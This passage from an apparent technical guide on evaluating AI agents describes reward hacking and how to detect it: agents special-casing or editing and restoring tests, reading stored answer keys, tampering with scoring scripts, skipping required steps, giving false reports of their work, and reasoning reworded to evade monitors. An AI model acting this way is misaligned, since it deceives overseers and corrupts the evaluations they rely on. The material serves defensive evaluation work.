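| Metric gaming | Scores rise | Scores rise if the trick works on the judge; flat if it fits only the old cases | New policy no better than the old one, or worse | No better, or worse, after the policy change |
| Changed traffic | No change | No change | Lower quality with old and new policy alike | Worse overall, but steady for each type of request |
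| Stale test set | Too high if answers leaked; too low if the expected answers are outdated | Same error if the holdout is equally old | Quality unchanged | No change |
| Software fault | Drop only if the tests run through the faulty software | Same as old cases | Drop under the affected conditions | Sudden drop for affected users |
| Model update | Shift up or down on the update date | Same shift, if the tests use the new model | Shift from the same date, often uneven across tasks | Shift from the same date |

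A change in the mix of requests can make an agent seem to get worse when it hasn't changed. Suppose an agent correctly handles 90% of simple refunds and 50% of disputed charges. If disputes make up 20% of its work and refunds the rest, it succeeds 82% of the time. If disputes grow to 50%, it succeeds 70% of the time. Comparing results within each type of request would show that the agent handles both as well as before.

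A test set with faulty or outdated expected answers can also cause a false alarm by failing good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change rather than every valid solution. A person who reads a sample of the failures can usually tell whether the agent or the test is wrong.

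The most useful experiment is to run the old and new versions of the agent on the same fresh cases and have people label the results without knowing which version produced them. If both do equally badly, the new version isn't the cause, and changed traffic becomes more likely. If the old version does better, the team can restore one part at a time, such as the prompt, the software or the model, to find which change caused the decline. This only works if the team still has the old version, which it may not if a provider hosts the model and has withdrawn it.

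The team should also rescore saved outputs from before the change with the current judge. If the scores are higher than the originals, the judge has changed. This test would have settled one of the main doubts about the April log. If the transcripts from 8–15 April had scored about 0.60 again, the higher scores for the later sessions would have needed an explanation other than a change in the judge.

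A higher score for worse work isn't enough to show metric gaming, because a software fault can happen to produce output that the judge scores highly. To establish gaming, the team also has to check whether a training run, an automatic optimiser or an engineer kept the change because it raised the score.

Two causes sometimes combine, as in Wahi's placeholder incident, where a software fault raised the score of a broken prompt and the loop kept the prompt. Fixing the error handling would have removed the fault, but the loop would still have kept the next edit that raised the score for the wrong reason.

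## Deterministic checks: what they catch and what they miss

A deterministic check is a program that always gives the same result for the same input. For example, a check that failed any response with a missing rating would have stopped the edit that replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder.

When a deterministic check looks up a refund in the company's records, the result depends on those records, not on whether the agent's message is apologetic, confident or full of headings. But an LLM judge reads the message, so anything in it can affect the score.

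However, a deterministic check can be wrong every time. The program that entered a 3 for each missing rating was deterministic, and it let the broken prompt win. An agent with tools may also be able to change the files that a check reads. A check is therefore useful only if its rule matches what people want and its data is out of the agent's reach. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) checked coding agents against three sources out of the agents' reach: tests run on a copy of the agent's files made after its environment had shut down, the operating system's count of network traffic, and a signed log of every tool call.

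### Checking the answer and its effects

The invented late-fee task from earlier illustrates the main kinds of check. The agent's function charges 2% a month on the full invoice instead of the unpaid balance, and a special case hides the error in the one test that would reveal it.

A reference match compares the output with a trusted answer. For example, the function must return €11.40 for a customer who still owes €190 on an invoice three months overdue. The string search that exposed the hacked run in Su's project was a loose version of this check.

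Checks that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "11.4" instead of "11.40". According to Gupta and Joshi, nearly every answer that rule-based mathematics checkers accept is correct, but these checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers, and rule-based checkers in general science accept only 35% to 58%. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on settings. Across four configurations of common checkers, they ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% for answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Checkers can also accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

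A state check looks at what the agent changed. After the fees go out, the customer's account should have one new charge of €11.40, and accounts that owe nothing should be unchanged. The second condition matters because an agent can do what the user asked and damage something else. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents this way on retail, travel and insurance requests. For a product return, the order, the refund and the support ticket must all be correct, and the check fails an agent that also opens a duplicate ticket. In 30 cases the benchmark adds a written rubric for the agent's final response, because a database check can't verify everything the response had to contain.

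### Checking how the agent got there

The final state can be right even if the agent skipped a required step. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success" and gives the example of an agent that completes a task by bypassing authorisation. Outcome checks give that agent the same score as one that followed the rules.

In the late-fee task, a program can confirm the replay of last year's invoices by searching the command log for a full replay that started after the last code change and finished without an error.

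Skipped steps may be common. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores for their final state and final message, and 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Many of these violations were probably harmless. In 11 instances the agent did arithmetic in its text instead of calling the required calculator, and its answer could still be right. But a later calculation might be wrong, and a check of the outcome alone wouldn't detect that the agent had stopped using the calculator.

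Counting the results is a simple way to catch missing tests. The agent in the example replayed 50 invoices, found six errors, and then excluded partly paid invoices. Its results file lists 44 passes and no failures. A check that compares the number of results with the number of invoices in the ledger would fail this run.

A software test pass rate based only on the tests that ran goes up when an agent skips a failing test. If 40 tests ran before the agent's change and 37 out of 37 pass afterwards, three are missing. A team therefore needs separate counts of the tests that passed, failed, were skipped or hit an error. *FeatureBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, extracts all four.

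Counts don't reveal a test that the agent weakened but left in place. Comparing the test files before and after the run usually does, unless the agent restores the original before the run ends. In three of Ghosh's runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited a test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next call, so the edits appeared only in the log of calls.

### Variants and holdouts

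A fresh variant is the same task with different details. For example, the fee on a new €500 invoice that is two months overdue with €210 unpaid should be €8.40. The agent's function would return €20.00, because its special case applies only to the invoice in the visible test.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies logic puzzles in which a model has to find a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Many models listed each train's direction instead, and the original check accepted the list because every direction was correct. A second check applied the same answer to logically equivalent versions of the puzzle, where a real rule still works but the list doesn't. Training with the original check produced this shortcut, and training with the second check eliminated it.

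A frozen holdout is a set of cases that a team reserves at the start and keeps out of the optimisation loop. In Wahi's later system, the loop receives only the overall holdout score, with no information about which cases failed. The software warns if the training score rises while the holdout score stays flat or falls. Seven of the ten suites had fewer than 20 cases, so they had no holdout.

Holdouts work best when they test something the visible tests leave out. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combined them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification already required these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets of tests.

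The agents came close to perfect scores on the visible tests, but often scored much lower on the hidden tests. One submission was a "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a 2,900-line table. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines. It reached 100 points on tasks with reference solutions above 25,000 lines, where a program could pass every visible test and fail every hidden one.

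Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Bugs in how a program's features interact would also produce a gap, even if the agent made no attempt to game the tests. Whatever its cause, the gap shows how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked the results of hidden (holdout) tests against human review. Three coding agents attempted 145 programming problems with clear requirements. The published percentages imply that nine submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Four of these were honest attempts that each failed a single hidden test, for example because they missed an unusual case. Two were reward hacks, and three used partial methods that don't solve the problem in general. Failing a hidden test is therefore a good reason to look at a submission, but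 isn't proof of cheating. Another three partial solutions passed every hidden test because the problem's tests didn't cover enough situations.

### Canary cases

A canary case is a test that no honest agent can pass. In the late-fee task, one could be a €100 invoice, one month overdue and completely unpaid, with an expected fee of €7.00. The correct fee is €2.00, so a function that returns €7.00 probably contains a special case. Wahi borrows the name from computer security, where a canary is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

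The faulty tests in *ImpossibleBench*, which Vaid also used, work the same way. *ImpossibleBench* either changed one expected value or added a test that contradicted an existing one. In one example, it changed the expected result of a function that counts certain integers in a range from 2 to 3.

A canary has to be impossible to pass without cheating. To check this for their software-repair tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the official fix and on the unchanged code. One of the two passed in 8.8% of the tasks with a changed value. The researchers discarded those tasks because some honest work would otherwise have counted as cheating.

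*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) extends the approach beyond tests. It plants opportunities to cheat that are designed so that a program can detect, without a judge, whether the agent used them.

### The agents that read the answer key

An accidental canary helped expose the most direct case of reward hacking in Wahi's report. The reference answer for one of the 47 cases in a contract-analysis suite mistakenly required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation, which no sensible reading of the contract would support.

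In early runs, the agents could read files, and their workspaces still contained results from previous evaluations. In the run that Wahi reconstructs, the agent began by reasoning normally about the contract. When it found the task ambiguous, it listed the files in its directory, opened a stored results file, and read the expected answer for the case. It then wrote, "We will output this exact string", and output it.

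These runs scored 47 out of 47, including the case that was impossible to pass. Wahi then deleted the stored results, removed the agents' file tools and ran the same skill again, and it scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%). Five other suites had the same problem.

| Suite | Cases | Score with stored answers | Score in a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
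| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

The stored answers hid which skills needed work. A team that saw six perfect scores would have had no reason to suspect that one skill failed almost two-thirds of its cases.

Neither a stricter judge nor an exact-match check would have caught this, because the agents submitted exactly what the reference required. The unpassable case caught it because a correct answer to that case was suspicious even without knowing how the answers had leaked.

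The clean scores may be a little low because removing the file tools caused other problems. In one set of runs, four cases timed out because the agent could no longer open a reference file that the prompt required it to read. Such problems could explain a few lost passes, but they don't explain why an agent flagged a full stop.

Canaries have limits too. An agent could fail the canary deliberately and copy the other answers, although Wahi hasn't seen this happen. When an LLM judge scores the answers, a pass on the canary could also mean the judge was too lenient, so someone still has to investigate. An optimiser shouldn't be given the canary among its failed cases, because it may try to "fix" the failure by telling the agent to flag full stops.

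### Giving the mechanical check the last word

Wahi's safeguards combine fixed rules with the LLM judge that reviews each proposed edit to an agent's prompt, but the software doesn't treat the judge's approval as final. An edit goes through three gates:

1. A program checks the text of the edit. It rejects an edit that adds more than one example or changes more than two instructions (five for a larger restructuring). It also rejects text that tells the agent to read files, run commands or search the web. Finally, it makes sure that the edited prompt still has a valid structure and asks for the same output format.
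2. The LLM judge reviews whether the edit is general, concise and workable.
3. The software applies the edit, reruns the training cases and compares the pass rates.

If $S$ is the current prompt and $p$ the proposed edit, the software applies the edit only when

$$M(p) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(p) = 1,$$

where $M$ is 1 if the edit passes all the mechanical checks, and $T$ is 1 if the judge approves it. It keeps the edit only when

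$$R(S \oplus p) \geq R(S),$$

where $R$ is the training pass rate and $S \oplus p$ is the edited prompt.

If a deterministic check rejects an edit, the edit is rejected even if the judge approves it, so an optimiser can't get a rule-breaking edit accepted by persuading the judge. The judge can still block an edit that breaks no rule.

This order also saves money, because an edit that breaks a simple rule never reaches the expensive stages. The text checks cost almost nothing, while rerunning a large suite costs roughly a thousand times as much as a review by the judge.

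Over roughly 50 rounds of optimisation, the safeguards logged 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 | One suite dropped from 88.9% to 33.3% |
| Edit told the agent to use tools | 3 | Instructions to read files or run commands |
| Too many examples | 2 | More than the one allowed |
| Placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 | The broken code-quality prompt |
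| Canary case passed | 1 | The stored contract answers |

The six edits in the top row passed the mechanical checks, and the judge approved them. The problem appeared only when the software ran the agent. The software then restored the old prompt. Reading an edit doesn't show a judge how the agent will behave with it.

Some of the other entries are less impressive. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed only one. It isn't clear whether the safeguards or a person caught the placeholder. Chance could have caused some of the smaller drops in pass rate.

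The bigger weakness is in the final gate. It compares pass rates mechanically, but an LLM judge helped determine which cases passed in nine of the ten suites. More importantly, silent policy degradation by definition doesn't lower the score, so it satisfies the gate's condition, $R(S \oplus p) \geq R(S)$. The edit that filled an agent's rationales with terms that the judge scored highly raised the pass rate, so this gate would have kept it. In all six reversals, the score had fallen.

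### Locking the evaluator

Some protections stop the agent from changing how the software scores its work, but don't judge the work themselves. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how well this works and how much overhead it adds. The agents had to improve machine-learning programs that assessed credit risk, classified images or detected sentiment in text. The scoring script was in the agent's workspace, and the prompt asked for a better score but didn't suggest changing the script.

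In about half of these natural-agent episodes, the agent tried to change how the software calculated or reported the score. When the researchers locked the evaluator, the software used a clean copy stored elsewhere instead of the agent's version. Successful tampering fell from about half of the episodes to none, but the median runtime rose by about 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent made no changes, full protection added only about 2% to the runtime.

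The drop to zero follows from the design, because editing a script that the software ignores can't change the score. The researchers also ran scripted attacks, which show what locking doesn't prevent.

| Protection | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted use of test data succeeded | Natural agents compromised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
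| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Locking the evaluator doesn't stop an agent from training its program on the test data, which would also make the score meaningless. No natural agent tried this, but the models (TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B) were small and old by current standards, so a more capable agent might.

The 50% figure is a poor estimate of how often agents cheat because it counts any edit to the evaluator, including clumsy edits that weren't meant to inflate the score. Also, two agent designs each supplied half of the episodes, so one design could have made nearly all of the edits.

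Thaman found a similar benefit with newer models. Simple changes to the environment lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing task success.

In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, agents almost never passed impossible tests when the tests were hidden, but they also did worse on the normal tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored their performance and stopped them from changing the tests, though they could still write code that special-cased them.

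### Rules cover only what someone thought of

Special-casing is hard to detect with a fixed rule because it can look like ordinary code. In Ghosh's main study, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cheated on impossible tasks 55 times, always by adapting their code to the faulty test. The deterministic rules caught 27 of these cheats.

One rule searched the agent's code for values from the tests. This works when the value is an unusual number, but one cheating program returned 0 whenever an input was 0, which many legitimate programs also do. The rule caught 20 of the 44 cheats set aside to test it, or 45%, below the 80% target Ghosh had set before the study.

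Wahi's scan for instructions to use tools has the same limitation. It searches for known phrases, so it can miss an edit that uses none of them but still leads the agent to open files.

Adding tests closes some gaps, but test suites for real software are hard to complete. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack that, for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests. Language models can write extra tests, but in the same study 61.9% of the tests they wrote to close such gaps were faulty and rejected the official fix.

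Teams can look for these weaknesses before an agent finds them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes "fuzzing" a checker, or feeding it many deliberately varied answers, before using it for training. A code checker might run only the visible tests or treat a printed message as evidence of success, and either mistake would reward programs that don't work.

### Correct work that fails

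Deterministic checks can also reject good work. Wahi's contract suites measured whether an agent had quoted the right passage by comparing its words with the reviewer's. If $A$ is the set of words in the agent's quotation and $B$ the set in the reviewer's, the agent passed when

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \geq 0.50.$$

So the words the two quotations share had to make up at least half of all the words in either one.

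Suppose a reviewer marked a passage containing 40 different words, and an agent quotes only the 16 that create the violation. The overlap is 16/40, or 0.40, and the agent fails. If it copies the whole passage and adds 40 irrelevant words, the overlap is 40/80, or 0.50, and it passes. An agent optimised against this check could therefore learn to quote too much. Wahi reports that agents and human reviewers both shorten long passages in ways that fail the threshold.

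File checks can also produce false positives. Gabor and colleagues flagged any change to the test files, which included six cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved the problem correctly and then deleted the test script. They suspect the model had learned in training to clean up temporary files. An early version of one of Ghosh's rules flagged a variable called "nc" because a networking program has the same name.

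False alarms like these can also make an optimisation loop lose a good edit. In one of Wahi's runs, an edited prompt made the agent return its findings as a list. The findings were correct, but the scoring script crashed because it expected a different format. Depending on how the surrounding software handled the crash, the loop either stopped or gave the prompt a score of zero and discarded it.

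### What still needs a judge or a person

A deterministic check can confirm that a refund exists, but it can't determine whether the agent explained the decision clearly or whether the customer deserved an exception. Proof checkers have the same limit. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean, which checks formal proofs, can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

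An LLM judge can help when detecting a cheat requires understanding what the code does. In Ghosh's study, a judge caught all 55 cheats while the deterministic rules caught 27, because the judge could recognise special-casing even when the code copied no value from the tests. Each method also flagged five of 202 honest runs. But in a small follow-up, the judge missed a network access attempt that the operating system had counted. The two methods covered different failures, and Ghosh recommends giving the judge a protected record to read.

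The judge achieved a perfect result under favourable conditions. The cheats were obvious, the tasks involved single functions, and no agent was being trained against the judge's verdicts. The judge also belonged to the same model family as the agents, so it could share some of their errors.

Wahi lists three failures that have no deterministic fix. They include ranking a stray semicolon above an illegal contract term and rejecting sound reasoning because it lacks an expected phrase. The judge itself made these mistakes, so a team can't hand such cases back to it. Someone who knows contracts has to decide which fault matters more and whether the reasoning is acceptable.

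People also have to check the reference answers that the software uses. The tax agreement was wrongly labeled "compliant", and a program that matched answers against that label would repeat the error until someone read the agreement.

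## Reading transcripts

An agent's transcript can show why the agent passed a check. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state the run leaves behind. Most deterministic checks examine the outcome, but a sufficiently detailed transcript also shows how the agent reached it.

Suppose a company wants to buy 500 units of a part and asks a research agent to compare five suppliers. The agent's instructions are to use each supplier's current price list and to leave blank any price it can't confirm. The table shows an invented transcript of the run.

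| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open supplier A's price list | €4.10 each |
| 2 | Open supplier B's price list | €3.95 each |
| 3 | Open supplier C's price list | Error: access denied |
| 4 | Search the web for supplier C's prices | Trade article from 2023: €3.60 each |
| 5 | Open supplier D's price list | €4.40 each |
| 6 | Open supplier E's price list | €3.70 each for 1,000 or more, €4.05 each for fewer |
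| 7 | Write the comparison file | A €4.10, B €3.95, C €3.60, D €4.40, E €3.70, each with a link to the supplier's price list |

The agent's final report reads, "I checked the current price lists of all five suppliers. Supplier C is cheapest at €3.60 per unit."

Of the four suppliers whose current prices the agent found, B is the cheapest for 500 units, and the agent has no current price for C. A program that checks for five prices and five links would still pass this work, and an LLM judge given only the report and the file might too.

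### What the record has to contain

Readers need every part of the transcript to find these errors. Without the instructions, they might accept the trade article as a sensible substitute for a page that wouldn't load, but using it violated the instruction to leave unconfirmed prices blank. The record should therefore include the system prompt and any stored memory that the agent received.

The transcript should include each tool call's arguments, which are the details the agent supplied with the call. If a log only records "opened a web page" five times, a reader can't tell whether the agent visited five suppliers or one supplier five times.

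Readers also need to see the raw results of the calls. From the actions alone, they would think the agent consulted all five price lists. Only the error message at step 3 shows that it never saw C's.

If the log recorded step 7 only as "wrote a file", a reader couldn't see that the agent had entered E's bulk price or linked C's old price to a page it couldn't open. Saving copies of the files before and after the run helps, but those copies wouldn't show an edit that the agent later reversed, as happened in some of Ghosh's runs.

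The definition on hamel.dev, a site with a widely used guide to evaluation, also covers retrieved documents and the steps of every agent and tool involved. This matters when one agent delegates work to another, because if the record contains only the second agent's report to the first, the reader has another claim and no evidence to check it against.

A summary can leave out the problem without containing a false statement. "The agent opened each supplier's price list, ran one extra search and wrote the comparison" is a fair description of the run if "opened" includes a failed attempt. A score of "pass" leaves out even more. Teams should therefore keep the original record, and the software around the agent should write it to a place the agent can't edit.

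### Comparing the report with the record

The reader can start at the end, by splitting the final report into separate claims and looking for the event that supports each one. The claim about "all five suppliers" requires five price lists that loaded, but the record contains only four. The claim that C is cheapest depends on an article from 2023.

The reader then lists the steps the instructions required and looks for each one. Making the list first helps because a skipped step leaves no entry in the record. In Transluce's study of coding sessions, the judge had the same difficulty with omissions. In the supplier case, the missing step is leaving a blank for C.

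Unusual success deserves attention too. If C's website had blocked the agent in nine earlier runs and the agent had left the price blank each time, a reader should ask what was different about a tenth run that produced a complete table. Speed can also be a clue, as when o3 used two tool calls for a log search that normally took about eight. A pass on a canary case is a stronger clue. In Wahi's contract suite, the transcript of such a pass showed the agent opening the stored answers.

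Teams tend to read failures because they want to fix them, but every false acceptance is among the passes, so a team that reads only failures will never find the supplier error.

Failures are still worth reading, because the test may be at fault. Anthropic advises that a task is more likely to be broken than too hard if a frontier model fails it in every one of many attempts. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found instructions that required a script but didn't specify where to save it. The tests checked only one location, so an agent could write a correct script and fail every time.

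### The nine-point gain

Marius Buleandra of Anthropic's Applied AI team described a misleading success in a talk at a conference run by Arize, which sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI systems. According to Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, he tested a newer model on an evaluation of an AI data analyst, and it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. He thought the gain was large enough to report to Anthropic's research team.

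Before sending the result, Buleandra read the transcripts. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned. Analysts often do this to keep results manageable, but here it also happened to avoid a defect in the test harness, the software that runs the agent and scores its work. After he repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

The newer model did perform differently, so the higher score wasn't noise, but it would have been a mistake to attribute the whole gain to better analysis. Rerunning the evaluation probably wouldn't have exposed that mistake, because the habit and the defect were both still there. The habit could even be a weakness in other work. For example, if a manager asks for every late order, a query with a limit of 100 may leave some out.

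This isn't clear evidence of reward hacking. Nothing in the account suggests that the model had information about the defect, or that an optimisation loop had selected the habit because it raised this score. But a team that used the evaluation to choose between prompts would have favoured those that produced LIMIT clauses.

Arize doesn't describe the defect, name the models, or give the scores before and after the repair. It also has a commercial interest in persuading teams to examine transcripts. The case is still useful because, whatever the exact numbers, a fault that hurts one model more than another will look like a difference in ability.

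Buleandra found the cause by comparing the two models' runs side by side. For such a comparison, Arize suggests first finding the cases whose results changed, then the point where the two runs diverge and the tool call or result that caused the divergence. It then suggests checking whether the grader treated both runs consistently and whether anything around the agent had changed.

Better failure labels might have exposed the problem sooner. Arize recommends labeling expired passwords, service timeouts and bad agent decisions as separate kinds of failure. If the harness defect had been labeled separately, the older model's score would have come with a count of the failures caused by the harness.

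### When there are too many transcripts to read

Buleandra said of reading transcripts, "There's no replacement for this." But an agent that works for several hours can make hundreds of decisions, and a busy product can produce hundreds of thousands of runs. If a careful reading takes 15 minutes, one person can read about 30 transcripts in a working day. A reader who has just seen 25 honest runs may also skim the next one.

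Software can help by choosing which transcripts people read. A cheap model can group similar runs, flag odd sequences of tool calls, and look for runs that succeeded in a suspicious way. A viewer can line up two runs at the point where they diverge. Arize still has a person who knows the task and the harness decide whether a change is a real improvement.

Some teams use an LLM judge to give every transcript a suspicion score. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, June 2026) tested a much cheaper alternative using transcripts from Terminal-Wrench. In this benchmark, some agents solved command-line tasks honestly and others exploited the programs that checked their work.

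Their detector has two parts. The first is a small language model with about 14 million parameters, which turns each transcript into a list of 128 numbers. These numbers place the transcript at a point in space, and training moves the points according to three yes-or-no labels: whether the run earned a reward, whether it hacked, and whether someone had told the agent to hack. The target distance between two transcripts is

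$$d_{ij} = \frac{2 \times (\text{number of labels that differ})}{3}$$

Two transcripts with identical labels should therefore be at the same point, and two that differ in one label should be about 0.67 apart. The second part is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the 128 numbers to estimate the probability that the run was a hack.

The researchers measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The last column below shows how many hacks each detector caught when allowed to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs.

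| Detector | AUC | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 690 transcripts | 0.9467 | 83.0% |
| Probe, 442 of those transcripts | 0.9650 | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.4 judge, the same 442 | 0.9510 | 71.3% |
| Probe, agent's reasoning removed | 0.6213 | 8.5% |
| Probe retrained without reasoning | 0.7631 | 22.8% |
| Terminal-Wrench's LLM judges, full reasoning | 0.9474 | 61.9% |
| Terminal-Wrench's LLM judges, reasoning removed | 0.9168 | 44.0% |

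The paper's main comparison, 0.9467 for the probe against 0.9510 for the judge, uses a different set of transcripts for each. The larger set includes runs where the agent was told to hack but failed, which are harder to separate from real hacks. On the same 442 transcripts, the probe did slightly better than the judge. Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that one judge call costs about a cent and the probe costs a ten-thousandth of that.

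A probe this accurate would still raise many false alarms when hacking is rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs were hacks, a probe that caught 83% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag about 17 hacks and 49 honest runs, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. A person could still read those 66 transcripts much faster than all 1,000.

The data also makes hacks easier to detect than they would be in real use. Every hack in the collection came from an agent told to hack. Terminal-Wrench had another model rewrite those agents' messages to remove references to hacking, but Belenky and colleagues found that 34.3% of the rewritten transcripts still mentioned the instruction to hack, and they discarded those. The honest transcripts didn't go through the same rewriting, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise the rewriter's style. The transcripts also came from only three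 agent models.

Belenky and colleagues also examined which actions their detectors relied on. For the original probe, more than half of the evidence in hacked runs came from the first fifth of the run. The agents typically inspected the checking program before they exploited it, so a reader who skips to the end of a long transcript can miss early evidence. The probe retrained without reasoning caught hacks largely through commands that searched for the checking program or for hidden answers. The hacks it missed mostly contained ordinary commands for listing and opening files, which agents also use routinely in honest runs.

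### Dating the start of hacking

The probe scores one transcript at a time, but some hacks are visible only across many outputs. For example, a medical answer that ends by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more looks normal on its own, but the phrase is suspicious if it grows steadily more common among the highest-scoring answers as training continues.

In the CHERRL project, Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for such changes in training logs. For each output, it receives the training step, the prompt, the response and the score the policy was trained on, along with the task's rubrics. It doesn't receive the clean score, the bonus for the planted feature, or any information about which feature the researchers planted.

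The agent has tools to read outputs from any step, test for known kinds of shortcut, run its own Python analyses, and keep track of its hypotheses. It usually starts by comparing early and late outputs, guesses what the shortcut is, and measures how often the suspected shortcut appears at steps in between. It then narrows the search to the steps where the suspected shortcut spreads. If it finds enough evidence, it reports a starting step, with examples and an explanation.

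The table compares its dates with the reference onsets described earlier. Claude Code, a general coding agent, received the same files but none of the special tools. The fixed monitor judged each of 16 evenly spaced steps separately, using three examples per step. Its input included the model's reasoning but no scores.

| Setting | Reference onset | Detection agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Fixed monitor |
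|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | 90 | no alert |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 86 | 110 | no alert |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 450 | no alert |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |

The detection agent was within 16 steps of the reference in five of the six runs. Its one large error, 82 steps, was on the format bias. That shortcut spread so gradually that the reference itself could be anywhere from step 301 to 443, depending on the thresholds. The fixed monitor missed half the runs. Giving the monitor the scores didn't help, which suggests that the agent's advantage came from comparing steps.

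These results don't measure false alarms on clean runs. All six runs contained established hacking, so a detector that always raised an alarm would also have missed nothing. The researchers had suitable clean runs, including the two settings where the policy never exploited the planted bias, and could have tested the agent on them for about five cents per run. Until someone does this, a team can't know how much to trust the agent's alerts.

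The agent can also date the hacking correctly but get the cause wrong. When run with a different model, it dated the self-praise hacking on HealthBench to step 459, one step before the reference, but described the shortcut as a format template. A team that trusted this explanation would have tried to fix the wrong bias.

In an early trial with a third model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last steps of a run. It recognised the hacking but dated it to step 631, whereas the reference was step 116. People can make the same mistake if they read only the latest outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that human auditors use the method that worked for the agent, which is to pick a suspicious feature, measure it at widely spaced steps, and then read closely around the point where it starts to spread. A convincing report would show that the feature was rare or weak before that point and kept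 earning reward afterwards.

The method has been tested on only one planted shortcut at a time, and each shortcut left visible traces in the text. The logs contained single responses, but a tool-using agent's run can last for hours.

### Why actions deserve more weight than explanations

The agent in the supplier case might have written at step 4, "Supplier C's list is temporarily unavailable, so I will use a reliable industry source." This sounds responsible, and a reader who sees it before the result may not notice that the source is years old or that the instructions required a blank. A reader who hides the agent's commentary and reads the actions and results first can form an independent view.

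LLM judges are also sensitive to what an agent writes about its work. Belenky and colleagues had a GPT-5.4 judge score runs for suspicion. The median score was 0.94 out of 1 for runs in which the agent had been told to hack but the benchmark recorded no successful hack, compared with 0.05 for ordinary honest runs. Some of the agents told to hack may have tried and failed, but others had solved the task legitimately. The researchers think the judge was reacting to mentions of the hacking instruction in the agents' reasoning.

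Wording can also hide a hack. Belenky and colleagues had a Claude model rewrite the agents' reasoning from 30 hacks that their probe had caught, using neutral technical language and leaving every command unchanged. The probe missed seven of the 30 after the rewrite.

Terminal-Wrench's LLM judges still reached an AUC of 0.9168 from actions and their results alone. These therefore contained much of the evidence, and the probe's accuracy dropped sharply without reasoning because the small model was bad at using it. The judges also did worse without the reasoning, and the share of hacks they caught at the 5% limit fell from 61.9% to 44.0%. An agent's explanation can help a reader understand why it opened a file or changed a setting.

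However, an agent's written reasoning may be incomplete or may not reflect what drove its action. On *CheatBench*, one agent wrote that it shouldn't look at another agent's designs, but opened them in its next action. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased, which means that reviewers can learn less about the model's conduct from what it writes.

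Training can make this worse. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor finds suspicious reasoning, the model earns the same reward for leaving that reasoning out of the transcript as for behaving honestly.

A record of an agent's actions is harder to falsify than what the agent says about them, because the surrounding software creates the record. When an agent opens a file, that software logs the call and returns the contents. This holds only if the agent can't edit the log and the log covers everything the agent can do. A command can start a program whose later actions don't appear in the transcript, which is why Ghosh used the operating system's count of network traffic.

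If an agent writes that it plans to copy the expected answers, a reviewer has good reason to check whether it did. But even if the agent writes that it is only checking the file format, the reviewer still has to look at what it opened and what it used afterwards. The record shows that €3.70 is the wrong price for 500 units, though it may not show whether the supplier agent misread E's price list or chose the lower price to make the table look better.

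## Combining judges, checks and human audits

Careful reading can establish what happened in one run, but an agent may complete thousands of runs for every one a person reads. An LLM judge can score all of them, but it makes errors. If people label a small sample of the same outputs, a team can measure those errors and correct the judge's overall score.

### Correcting a judge's score

Suppose a share $q$ of an agent's outputs is good. The judge accepts a fraction $t$ of the good ones (its true acceptance rate) and a fraction $f$ of the bad ones (its false acceptance rate). The share it accepts overall is then

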